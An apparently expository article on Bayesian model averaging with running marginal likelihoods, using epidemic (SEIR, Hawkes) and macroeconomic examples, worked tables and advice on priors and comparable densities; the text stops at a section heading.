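# Combining forecasts from structurally different models by Bayesian model averaging with running marginal likelihoods

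## Why forecasters combine models of different kinds

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for combining forecasts from several models of the same quantity. Each model gives its own probabilities for the next observation. BMA averages these probabilities, giving more weight to models that assigned high probability to past observations before they were made. Economists use it to forecast output and inflation, meteorologists to forecast the weather, and epidemiologists to track infections.

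A forecasting model is a set of assumptions about how a quantity arises, precise enough to predict future observations from past ones. Most models have parameters, which are numbers the forecaster has to learn from data, such as the average time a patient stays infectious. Often the forecaster also has several models based on different ideas, and no good reason to be sure of any of them.

### Forecasts as probabilities

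A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible values of the next outcome, using only data available beforehand. A single-figure forecast, such as "2 per cent growth", leaves out these probabilities. The Bank of England's fan charts are a well-known example of a predictive distribution. *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Bank has published them every quarter since 1996 for growth and inflation. The Bank draws the shaded bands so that, in its judgement, growth would fall in the darkest central band 30 times out of 100 and somewhere inside the fan 90 times out of 100.

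A simple weather model shows where such probabilities come from. It treats every day in some town as wet with the same probability, whatever happened the day before. The forecaster thinks this probability is either 0.2 or 0.6 and finds the two equally plausible, so each value starts with probability one half. These starting probabilities are the prior. The model's predictive probability of a wet first day is the average, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

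The first day is wet. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of rain under that value, then rescales the results to sum to one. Rain was three times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.2, so the forecaster now puts probability 0.75 on 0.6 and 0.25 on 0.2. These revised probabilities are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next day. The predictive probability of a wet second day is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

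*Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general case, which works the same way except that an integral replaces the two-term sum when a parameter is continuous. Few realistic models allow an exact answer, so forecasters usually estimate the average by simulation.

Suppose the second day is wet too. The model gave probability 0.4 to the first outcome and 0.5 to the second. Each of these is an incremental marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gave, one step ahead, to the outcome that occurred, averaged over its parameters. Their product, 0.2, is the model's marginal likelihood, also called the model evidence. It is the probability that the model, with its prior, gave to the whole record before either day was observed. A forecaster who set the parameter to 0.6 after seeing both wet days would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but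 that figure relies on a parameter chosen when the outcomes were already known.

Products of many small probabilities are awkward to handle, so forecasters usually add logarithms. The log score of a model $M$ over $T$ observations is

$$\text{log score}(M) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M),$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome at time $t$ and the bar means "given". For a quantity on a continuous scale, such as inflation, a probability density takes the place of the probability. Higher is better. The weather model scores log 0.4 + log 0.5, about −1.61, which is also log 0.2. Counted from the first observation, then, the log score is just the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Some writers flip the sign so that smaller is better, among them Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*.

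The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model loses 0.69 points if it gave the outcome a probability of 0.5, 4.6 points if it gave 0.01, and infinitely many if it gave zero. *Time-varying Combinations of Predictive Densities using Nonlinear Filtering* (Billio, Casarin and colleagues, 2012) notes this sensitivity to rare events, which matters when a single bad week seems to decide a comparison between models.

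### Noise, parameters and models

The weather example contains three kinds of uncertainty. The first is noise in the outcome: a forecaster who knew that the daily probability of rain was exactly 0.6 still could not tell whether tomorrow would be wet. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numerical values in a given model, here whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.6. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which model in the set to use. For example, the days may not be independent, because rain today may make rain tomorrow more likely. A model with this dependence might assign probability 0.5 to rain on the first day and probability 0.7 to each later day having the same weather as the day before. It would have given the two wet days probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, compared with 0.2 under the model with independent days. This favours the model with dependence, but two days are very little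 evidence.

More data normally reduces parameter uncertainty but not noise. Model uncertainty is easier to miss, because a single model's predictive distribution is calculated as if that model's assumptions were true. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) criticised the standard practice of their day for ignoring model uncertainty. Analysts searched for a good model and then treated it as if it had generated the data, which made their conclusions overconfident and their decisions riskier than they thought.

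The choice of model can change even the sign of an estimate. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) describes a 2012 study in which Durlauf and colleagues estimated how far capital punishment deters murder, using 20 models that differed in such matters as the form of the regression and the treatment of states with no murders. Their estimates of net lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. An analyst who had used only one of these models would have reported a single estimate with a margin of error, and readers would not have known that the other models gave different results.

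### What "structurally different" means

Much of the literature on BMA concerns a narrower problem than the one here. An economist has a list of variables that might explain growth, for example, and does not know which belong in a regression. With $k$ candidate variables there are $2^k$ possible regressions, one for each subset. One dataset that Steel discusses has 41 candidates for 72 countries, which makes about 2.2 trillion models. But each model is the full regression with some coefficients set to zero, and the intercept and the size of the errors mean the same thing in all of them.

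Structurally different models make different assumptions about how the observations arise. They have different parameters and often different hidden quantities, and in general no choice of parameter values turns one model into the other. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) uses two such models.

One of the two models is SEIR, a compartmental model that divides a fixed population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed by recovery or death. Every day a random number of people move from each group to the next, and new infections tend to increase with the number of infectious people. The forecaster sees only the reported cases and has to infer the sizes of the groups.

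The other is a discrete-time Hawkes process, a self-exciting count model with no exposed or infectious group, in which past cases directly raise the expected number of new ones. The expected count for today is a small allowance for imported cases plus a weighted sum of earlier counts, with the most weight on recent days. The model multiplies that sum by the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infectious person infects, and scales the whole down as the pool of people still at risk shrinks. Instead of the SEIR model's parameters for the average length of the latent and infectious periods, it has one for how quickly the influence of past cases fades.

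Structural difference is a matter of degree. Temfack and Wyse let transmission drift over time in both models and use the same family of distributions for the noise in the reported counts. They also cite a 2018 result by Rizoiu and colleagues that a Hawkes model with a finite population has the same expected rate of new infections as a simple compartmental model without the exposed group, provided that no cases arrive from outside and infectious periods follow an exponential distribution.

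The three past comparisons that Temfack and Wyse list do not settle whether Hawkes or compartmental models forecast better. Bertozzi and colleagues found in 2020 that a Hawkes model did worse than compartmental models on COVID-19 data from US states early in the epidemic. Kresin and colleagues reported in 2021 that a Hawkes model cut forecast error by 20 to 30 per cent relative to SEIR in most cases, and Park and colleagues put the improvement at 38 per cent for the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak. All three findings may well be right about their own data, but a health agency in the first weeks of a new outbreak does not know which of them its case will resemble.

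Economics has a similar pair of models. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive the movements of the economy from a theory of how households, firms and governments make decisions. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, describes them as the workhorse of modern macroeconomics, which monetary and fiscal authorities use for forecasting and policy analysis. A vector autoregression (VAR) is a purely statistical model that predicts each series from recent values of all the series, without a theory of why they move together. For example, a typical DSGE model has a parameter for households' willingness to postpone spending, which has no counterpart in a VAR.

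Both kinds of model still give probabilities for next quarter's inflation, so a forecaster can score them in the same way. *Sparse Bayesian vector autoregressions in huge dimensions* (2017), for example, computes a log score for each one-quarter-ahead forecast, adds the new quarter to the data, re-estimates the model, and repeats. This procedure doesn't depend on what the parameters mean, so it would also work for a DSGE model.

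The lack of common parameters limits what a forecaster can average. As Steel explains, BMA applies to quantities that have the same interpretation in every model. In the epidemic pair, a forecaster can average the next case count and the reproduction number, but not the number of people currently in the exposed group, which exists only in the SEIR model.

### One model, equal weights or weights from past performance

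A forecaster with several models can pick one, average their forecasts with equal weights, or average them with weights that depend on how well each model has forecast so far.

Steel grants that picking one model is natural when the aim is to find the true model and the set is known to contain it. For prediction, however, Steel argues that someone who wants to know next year's inflation has no reason to make the answer conditional on one model. John Bates and Clive Granger made a similar case in 1969, in an article reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They argued that the rejected forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use variables that the chosen one ignores, or assume a different form for the relationship between the variables.

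Structurally different models that run on the same data fall into the latter category, and Bates and Granger warned that combining such forecasts does not necessarily improve on the better of the two. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, quotes a later remark by Granger that when two forecasts use the same information, a combination can beat both only if both fall short of the best possible forecast. That condition is easy to meet in practice, since hardly anyone thinks that an SEIR model or a Hawkes process is the best possible account of an epidemic. Even when one model is better, the forecaster has to find out which from limited data.

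Averaging helps most when the errors of different models tend to cancel. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, observe that this rarely happens in practice, because forecasters usually build their models from overlapping information and with similar methods. Using models with different structures is an obvious way to make the errors less similar, though a bad model will still make the combined forecast worse.

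Both ways of averaging are linear pools, meaning weighted averages of predictive distributions with non-negative weights that sum to one. An equal-weight pool gives each of $K$ models the fixed weight $1/K$. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has combined its panel's probability forecasts this way since 1968, according to Aastveit and colleagues. Equal weights add no estimation error because they are not estimated, and they have proved surprisingly hard to improve on. However, a model that has forecast poorly for years keeps the same weight as the others.

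Weights based on past performance remove that drawback, but they have to be learned from data. BMA derives them from probability theory. It treats the identity of the model as one more unknown and weights each model by its posterior probability, which combines its prior probability with its marginal likelihood. Other schemes choose weights to maximise the past score of the mixture itself.

### From airline passengers to sequential averaging

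*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces the idea of combining estimates to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for merging two estimates of the same coefficient. He concluded that the formula was unusable because it required knowing how the errors were distributed.

Modern work on combining forecasts began with an example in a 1963 paper on quality control by the statistician George Barnard. In the example, which used airline passenger data, a simple average of two forecasts had a smaller mean squared error than either forecast. In 1965 Harry Roberts combined probability distributions instead of single numbers. Billio and colleagues describe his combined distribution for two experts' predictions as essentially a weighted average of the posterior distributions of two models, and so very close to Bayesian model averaging. Bates and Granger, who also used airline data, gave the first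 general analysis of combining point forecasts. They derived the weights from each forecast's past errors to minimize the combination's error variance.

Edward Leamer described Bayesian model averaging in 1978, but the integrals in the marginal likelihood were too hard for most people to compute until the 1990s, when more computing power and new simulation methods became available. The 1999 tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues collected those methods and included worked examples.

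Most of this work analysed a complete dataset at once, but forecasters receive data gradually. In 2010 Adrian Raftery and colleagues introduced dynamic model averaging, which updates the weights with each observation and discounts older observations using a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) explains that a factor of 1 discounts nothing and so gives ordinary BMA.

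Other researchers built sequential versions using simulation, but Temfack and Wyse point out that these typically treat each model's parameters as known, which they are not early in an epidemic. Their method uses SMC² (sequential Monte Carlo squared), which simulates a model's hidden state separately for each of many draws of its parameters. They run it on the SEIR and Hawkes models side by side, using each new case count to update both the parameter estimates within each model and the weights given to the two models.

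## Updating the weights after each observation

When a new observation arrives, a forecaster using BMA multiplies each model's current weight by the probability that model gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The forecaster does not have to go back over the whole record, because each model's marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities its one-step forecasts gave to the observed outcomes.

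### Splitting the marginal likelihood

The probability of rain on both of two days is the probability of rain on the first day times the probability of rain on the second day given rain on the first. Applied repeatedly, the same product rule splits a record of any length:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid M) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M).$$

The left side is the marginal likelihood of model $M$, and each factor on the right is an incremental marginal likelihood. The equation holds for any probability model, even when the observations are not independent, so it applies to an SEIR model, a Hawkes process and a VAR.

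Each factor is an average over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M) = \int p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M)\, d\theta.$$

The second term in the integral is the posterior for the parameters just before $y_t$ arrived, so the averaging distribution changes from one factor to the next. In the weather model with independent days, averaging the probability of two wet days over the prior gives 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.2, the same as the product of the one-step probabilities, 0.4 × 0.5. Using the prior for both days would give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is wrong because it doesn't update the parameter's distribution after the first wet day.

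### The recursion

Write $w_{t,k}$ for the weight of model $M_k$ after $t$ observations, with $w_{0,k}$ as its prior probability. Bayes' rule makes $w_{t,k}$ proportional to the prior probability times the marginal likelihood so far. A new observation adds one factor to the marginal likelihood and leaves the earlier factors alone, so

$$w_{t,k} = \frac{w_{t-1,k}\; p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{t-1,j}\; p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_j)}.$$

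Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, use this form to forecast as data arrive. The forecaster publishes the combined forecast for period $t$ using the weights $w_{t-1,k}$ and updates them only after seeing $y_t$. The denominator is therefore the probability or density that the BMA forecast gave to the outcome.

If the two weather models start with equal weights, the weight of the model with independent days drops to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44 after the first wet day, and to 0.44 × 0.5 / (0.44 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.7) = 0.36 after the second.

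With two models, it is often easier to think in odds. The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the two incremental marginal likelihoods. Over a whole record, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, partly credits the term to Alan Turing, who called it the "factor" in his wartime work.

The update needs only one number per model per period, however different the models' structures are.

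In practice the forecaster should store marginal likelihoods as logarithms. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, scored three models on US data for 184 quarters, from 1966 to 2011. The models were a DSGE model, a VAR, and a dynamic factor model, which attributes the movements of many series to a few hidden common forces. The best of the three had a log score of −1083.86, so its marginal likelihood was about 10⁻⁴⁷¹. The standard computer format for decimal numbers rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero. Once a weight is zero it stays zero, because the recursion only multiplies. Waxman and colleagues warn that BMA can get stuck on the wrong model in this way. The forecaster can avoid this by adding up each model's log scores, subtracting the largest total from every total, and only then converting the results to weights.

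### Why each term is a fair test

An incremental marginal likelihood measures how well a model forecast an outcome that was not used to make the forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, calls this condition "no peeping". Mattei traces the predictive use of the factorisation back at least to Dawid's 1984 paper on prequential analysis, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential".

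Testing a model on data used to fit it makes the model look better than it is. *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls this "substitution bias". Cross-validation avoids the direct form of this bias by holding out some observations and predicting them from the rest. But observation 3 may help to predict observation 7 in one round, while observation 7 helps to predict observation 3 in another. One-step forecasts in time order avoid both problems.

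The two approaches are closely related when the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated measurements of the same thing. Suppose someone holds out $p$ of $n$ observations, predicts each of them from the remaining $n - p$, and averages the log probabilities over every choice of the $p$. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that these averages, summed over $p = 1, 2, \dots, n$, equal the log marginal likelihood. For the two wet days, predicting either day from the other gives log 0.5, predicting each without any observations gives log 0.4, and the sum is log 0.2.

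They also proved that, for such data, the marginal likelihood is the only Bayesian score of its kind whose total stays the same however one orders or groups the observations. For example, if a health agency receives a week of daily case counts at once, it will get the same weights whether it updates them once with the joint probability of all seven counts or seven times with one count each.

Hindsight can still affect the weights in two ways. The first is through revised data. Amisano and Geweke estimated their models only on quarters before the one they were forecasting, but they used figures as revised by February 2012, which nobody had in 1966. The second is through the model's design. Their DSGE model is the one Smets and Wouters published in 2007, so its builders knew most of the history on which the study tested it. The formula cannot correct for this because it assumes the model was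 specified before the first observation. A health agency that fixes its models at the start of an outbreak and scores them as counts arrive avoids the second problem, though late reports may still change the counts.

### Why needless flexibility lowers the product

A flexible model can fit more datasets than a simple one, but its probabilities must still sum to one, so any probability it gives to datasets that do not occur is unavailable for the one that does. Mattei illustrates this with a single observation $x$. Under the simple model, $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, while the flexible model treats the mean as an unknown parameter with a normal prior centred on 0 with variance $s^2$. Averaging over that prior gives $x$ a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1 + s^2$.

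Take $s^2 = 3$ and suppose that $x = 1$. The simple model's forecast gives this observation a density of 0.24, and the flexible model's gives it only 0.18, because the flexible model's mean was unknown in advance. With its mean set to 1, the flexible model would fit perfectly and give a density of 0.40. If instead $x = 3$, the forecast densities are 0.004 for the simple model and 0.065 for the flexible one, so the flexibility helps. The simple model gives the higher density whenever $x$ is within about 1.36 of zero.

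The same happens with longer records. Fong and Holmes generated 100 observations from a straight line plus noise and compared three models: a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. The quadratic includes every straight line as a special case, so its best fit is never worse than the line's. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and the curvature, the log marginal likelihoods were −158.82 for the constant, −156.26 for the line and −157.80 for the quadratic. With equal prior probabilities, the weights are 0.06, 0.77 and 0.17. The quadratic received less weight than the line because it also had to estimate a curvature whose true value was zero.

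This penalty depends on the prior as well as on the structure of the model. No one sets it by hand, and it is not a fixed amount per parameter. When Fong and Holmes reduced the prior variance to 0.1, the gap between line and quadratic shrank from 1.54 to 0.55, although the number of parameters was the same. A prior that already keeps the curvature small assigns less probability to strongly curved data, so the penalty is smaller.

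A flexible model tends to make worse one-step forecasts early on, while it is still learning its parameters. van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, give an example using the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicted each character from the character before it, and the other from the two characters before it. The second model has many more probabilities to learn, and it predicted worse for roughly the first 100,000 characters. By then it was about 40,000 bits behind, where one bit is a factor of two in probability. It predicted better after that, but did not make up the 40,000 bits until about character 310,000.

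### A five-period example

Suppose two models forecast the same quantity using normal distributions with different means. The standard deviation is always 2 for model A and 4 for model B, so A's forecasts are more confident. Each model starts with weight 0.5.

A normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ that misses by $e$ gives the outcome a density of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

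In period 1, A misses by 1 and B by 2, which gives densities of 0.176 and 0.088. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.088 and 0.044, which sum to 0.132, so A's new weight is 0.088 / 0.132 = 0.67. The remaining rows of the table repeat this calculation, each starting from the weight in the row above.

| Period | A's error | B's error | A's density | B's density | A's density ÷ B's | A's weight afterwards |
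| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1760 | 0.0880 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1210 | 0.0997 | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −6 | −3 | 0.0022 | 0.0753 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1760 | 0.0967 | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.1995 | 0.0605 | 3.30 | 0.30 |

In period 2, A gained weight even though its central forecast was off by 2 and B's was exactly right. B's distribution was so wide that its density at the outcome was only 0.0997. A's miss was one standard deviation, an ordinary error for that model, and its narrower distribution still gave the outcome a higher density.

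In period 3, A missed by three standard deviations and B by less than one. The outcome was about 34 times as probable under B, so the odds went from 2.4 to 1 in favour of A to 14 to 1 against it. The size of the miss matters a great deal because the log density falls with the square of the error. If A's error had been 4 instead of 6, and B's had stayed the same, A's weight would have dropped only to 0.47.

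A regains weight more slowly than it lost it. If both models forecast perfectly, A's density is only twice B's, because its standard deviation is half as large, so after period 3 A would need four such periods in a row to get back above one half. A confident model gains a little weight in each period where both models do well, and it can lose all of those gains in a single bad period. This is reasonable if the bad period shows that A's standard deviation is too small. But A loses just as much weight if the cause was a one-off data error, so a large jump in the weights is a good reason to check the observation behind it.

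The order of the periods does not affect the final weights. If the same five pairs of densities came in any other order, A's weight would still end at 0.30, because the recursion multiplies the same five ratios. An old surprise therefore counts as much as a recent one, which is one reason some forecasters discount the past or, like Temfack and Wyse, compute the weights only from a recent window.

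### A floor and a ceiling for BMA

The log score of BMA over a whole record depends only on the models' marginal likelihoods. Write $L_{k,t}$ for the marginal likelihood of model $k$ after $t$ observations, with $L_{k,0} = 1$, and give the $K$ models equal prior probabilities. The weight of model $k$ before period $t$ is then $L_{k,t-1}$ divided by the sum of all the models' marginal likelihoods at that point. Multiplying $L_{k,t-1}$ by the model's next incremental marginal likelihood gives $L_{k,t}$. The density that BMA gives to $y_t$ is therefore

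$$p_{\text{BMA}}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{\sum_{k} L_{k,t}}{\sum_{k} L_{k,t-1}}.$$

When we multiply these fractions over all $T$ periods, each numerator cancels the next denominator. Only the last numerator and the first denominator remain, and the first denominator is $K$. So

$$\text{log score}(\text{BMA}) = \log\left(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{k,T}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is an average, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. It also cannot be less than the largest member divided by $K$, since none of the others is negative. If $L_{\max}$ is the marginal likelihood of the model that turned out best, then

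$$\log L_{\max} - \log K \;\le\; \text{log score}(\text{BMA}) \;\le\; \log L_{\max}.$$

With equal priors on $K$ models, BMA's cumulative log score is never above that of the best single model and at most $\log K$ below it. This limit is 0.69 for two models and 2.30 for ten, regardless of the number of observations. With unequal priors, the limit is minus the log of the best model's prior probability, so BMA could finish 4.6 points behind a best model whose prior was 0.01. Van Erven and colleagues stress that the result holds for any data, and it does not require any of the models to be true.

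According to Waxman and colleagues, BMA's log score falls short of the best model's by exactly the log of that model's final weight divided by its prior weight. In the five-period example, B finishes ahead with a log score of −12.46, compared with −13.31 for A. B's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.70, so the shortfall should be log(0.70/0.5) = 0.34. BMA's log score is −12.80, which is 0.34 lower than B's.

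The results of the macroeconomic study match the formula on real data. Over the full 184 quarters, BMA scored −1084.96, and the dynamic factor model, the best of the three, scored −1083.86. The gap of 1.10 is log 3, the maximum under the bound, because the best model's weight had risen from one third to almost exactly one. Amisano and Geweke also scored 2008 to 2011 separately, starting from equal weights. The best model finished that period with a weight of 0.84, and the gap was 0.93.

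A reported BMA score above that of every individual model therefore usually means that someone applied the final weights to the whole record. Amisano and Geweke say that researchers most often report this version, although no forecaster could have achieved it at the time. For 2008 to 2011, the BMA score is −99.93 with the final weights and −101.68 with weights updated each quarter, compared with −100.75 for the best model. In the example, using the final weights of 0.30 and 0.70 in all five periods would likewise raise the score from −12.80 to −11.74.

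### Equal weights have no such ceiling

An equal-weight pool of A and B gives each outcome the average of the two densities. The next table compares log scores for each period, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Period | A | B | BMA | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.74 | −2.43 | −2.02 | −2.02 |
| 2 | −2.11 | −2.31 | −2.17 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −6.11 | −2.59 | −3.75 | −3.25 |
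| 4 | −1.74 | −2.34 | −2.28 | −1.99 |
| 5 | −1.61 | −2.81 | −2.57 | −2.04 |
| Total | −13.31 | −12.46 | −12.80 | −11.51 |

The equal-weight pool beat both models and BMA overall, although one of the models did better than the pool in every period (A in four, B in one). The pool stayed fairly close to the better model each time and avoided most of the damage from A's very poor forecast in period 3. BMA shifted weight towards A just before that forecast, then towards B just before A recovered.

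BMA with equal priors averages over $K$ accounts of the record, and in each account a single model generates every observation. Multiplying out the equal-weight pool's densities gives an average over $K^T$ accounts, one for each way of assigning a model to each period:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t} = \frac{1}{K^T} \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_T} p_{k_1,1}\, p_{k_2,2} \cdots p_{k_T,T},$$

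where $p_{k,t}$ is the density that model $k$ gave to $y_t$. In the example, BMA averages two accounts and the pool averages 32. The 32 include A, A, B, A, A, which would have scored −9.78. The pool can never beat the best such sequence, but it can easily beat the best single model when the lead changes hands.

In predicting the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, a forecaster who switched from the simpler model to the more complex one after 100,000 characters would, by character 310,000, have been about 40,000 bits ahead of either model used throughout. BMA could not have captured any of that gain. Van Erven and colleagues designed an alternative that averages over sequences of models and favours those with few switches.

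This is consistent with the standard claim that BMA is optimal. Steel lists optimal probabilistic prediction under the log score among its attractions, but BMA is optimal on average over datasets generated by the models in the set, at the frequencies the prior assigns to them. If one model produced the whole record, moving the weight towards it is right. If none of them did, the optimality result no longer applies, though the floor still holds.

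Equal weights put no comparable floor under the cumulative score. The pool can fall behind the best model by up to $\log K$ in any one period, as Amisano and Geweke note for their three models, and these losses can keep adding up. If the errors of period 3 had occurred in all five periods, B would have scored −12.93, BMA −13.63 and the equal-weight pool −16.25, and the pool would have lost about 0.66 more points to B in each further period with the same errors. Five invented observations are enough to show that an equal-weight pool can beat the best single model, but not how often it does.

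## Choosing models and priors so that the weights are comparable

The updating rule turns any set of positive numbers into weights that sum to one, even if the numbers aren't comparable. Before starting, a forecaster therefore has to make sure that all the models predict the same quantity and that no model gains or loses weight through an arbitrary choice of prior.

### What has to match

Every model must give a probability or density to the same outcomes on the same dates. Mistakes often happen at the start of a record. A VAR that predicts each quarter from the previous four cannot forecast the first four quarters, but a model that uses only the previous quarter can start with the second. If the forecaster scores each model from its own first forecast, the VAR's marginal likelihood has three fewer factors. In Amisano and Geweke's US data, the best model's cumulative log score fell by an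 average of 5.9 per quarter, so leaving out one typical quarter would multiply a model's odds by about 360. The forecaster should start the weights at the first date that all the models can forecast, and leave out any later date that one of them misses.

The models' densities must also use the same units and transformation of the outcome, because a density is a probability per unit. Switching every model from percentages to fractions multiplies all the densities by 100 and does not change the weights. But if one model forecasts a price and another forecasts its logarithm, the second model's density must be divided by the price before the two are comparable. For log densities, this means subtracting the logarithm of the price. A thread on the user forum of the statistical program Stan, *Jacobian correction to likelihood of transformed response*, discusses a worked example.

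Probabilities cannot be compared with densities. *AIC and combined discrete/continuous models* (2025), a blog post, simulates 100 counts, each the number of successes in 20 trials. It fits a normal and a binomial distribution and compares them by AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for parameters, where lower is better. The normal model scores 424.4 and the binomial 420.8, so the two look close. Dividing the counts by 20 changes the normal model's score to −174.7, while the binomial stays at 420.8. Both models fit as well as before, but the normal distribution is now one-twentieth as wide, so every density is 20 times as large.

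The forecaster can fix this by using a probability from the continuous model instead of a density. If the outcome is 100 cases, this is the probability that the model gives to the interval from 99.5 to 100.5. Another Stan thread, *Comparing a poisson model to a betabinomial model using loo-cv*, recommends this kind of conversion and adds that two count models can be compared directly even if they use different distributions. The software must also keep every constant in the formula. Some programs drop factors such as $\sqrt{2\pi}$, which doesn't affect a comparison of two normal models but distorts a comparison of a normal model with a gamma model.

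A model that produces only a point forecast does not provide a predictive density. The forecaster can add a distribution for the model's errors, but that distribution then becomes part of the model and affects its weight.

### Observation noise is part of the model

Both epidemic models use a negative binomial distribution for the reported count. If a model's expected count is $\lambda$, the variance is $\lambda + \phi\lambda^2$, where $\phi$ measures how much more the counts vary than under a Poisson distribution. Temfack and Wyse estimate a separate $\phi$ for each model. They argue that the two models generate infections through different hidden mechanisms, so their forecasts vary by different amounts. Separate values also let them run the two estimation procedures independently.

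Suppose both models' forecasts have a mean of 100 cases, but one has $\phi = 0.01$ and the other $\phi = 0.1$. Their standard deviations are about 14 and 33. If 100 cases occur, the probability of that count is 0.028 under the first model and 0.012 under the second, so the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 2.4. If 140 occur, the probabilities are 0.0008 and 0.0048, so the odds shift towards the second by a factor of about six. The weights can therefore change a lot even when the models have the same expected course of the epidemic.

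The weights therefore depend on how well each model describes both transmission and noise. Using the same value of $\phi$ in both models would not avoid this, since that value might suit one of them better. Estimating each model's noise level from the data is safer. A forecaster who sets $\phi$ by hand should recalculate the weights with other plausible values.

### How a vague prior lowers a model's weight

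A very wide prior usually works for estimating a parameter, but it can badly distort the model weights. Forecasters often choose such a prior when they know little about the parameter, thinking that the result will then depend only on the data.

Mattei's two models can also be used for a series of independent observations with variance 1. The simple model fixes the mean at 0, and the flexible one gives it a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation $\tau$. Each model starts with weight 0.5, and the 25 observations average 0.5. The table also shows the weight after one observation, assuming the first is exactly 0.5.

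| $\tau$ | Flexible model's final estimate of the mean | Its weight after 1 observation | Its weight after 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The estimate hardly moves, and so neither does the model's forecast for observation 26. Yet its weight falls from 0.80 to 0.04.

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives the exact formula. After $n$ observations with average $\bar{y}$, the odds in favour of the simple model are

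$$\sqrt{1 + n\tau^2}\; e^{-s z^2/2}, \qquad \text{where } z = \bar{y}\sqrt{n} \text{ and } s = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + n\tau^2}.$$

Here $z = 2.5$. Once $n\tau^2$ is large, $s$ is close to 1 and the exponential term is nearly constant, but the square root keeps growing in proportion to $\tau$. Making the prior ten times as wide therefore multiplies the odds against the flexible model by about ten. In this example, the preference switches from the flexible model to the simple one when $\tau$ passes about 4.5.

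Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) explains that a prior meant to be vague about the mean becomes "informative" in favour of the simpler model. An improper prior that is uniform over an infinite range is worse. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that such a prior has no normalizing constant, so the marginal likelihood contains an arbitrary factor, which need not cancel when the models have different parameters.

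Lovric also shows that switching between two ordinary priors can change which model is favored. With 50 observations and $z = 2$, the odds for the simple model are 0.83 when $\tau = 0.8$ and 1.47 when $\tau = 1.5$. This is a serious problem for a researcher who has to choose one hypothesis. It matters less for averaging, because the flexible model's weight only drops from 0.55 to 0.40. The large distortions come from priors that are wider than anyone's beliefs.

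Steel stresses that the weights remain sensitive to the prior as the sample grows, although estimates within each model usually become robust. Enough data can still outweigh the prior's effect on the odds. For example, if 100 observations averaged 0.5, the flexible model would have a weight above 0.99 even with $\tau = 100$. The prior's influence is most worrying with short records and with models that forecast about equally well.

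Structurally different models make the problem harder because they share no parameter on which to set the same prior. A prior of width 1 on the rate at which people leave the exposed group in an SEIR model has no equivalent in a Hawkes process. The forecaster can instead compare the data that the priors imply, by simulating epidemics from each model before any cases arrive. The simulations will show, for example, whether one of the models gives a non-negligible probability to ten million cases in the first week. Such a model will lose weight early on, even if it is otherwise good.

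### Using the first observations only for training

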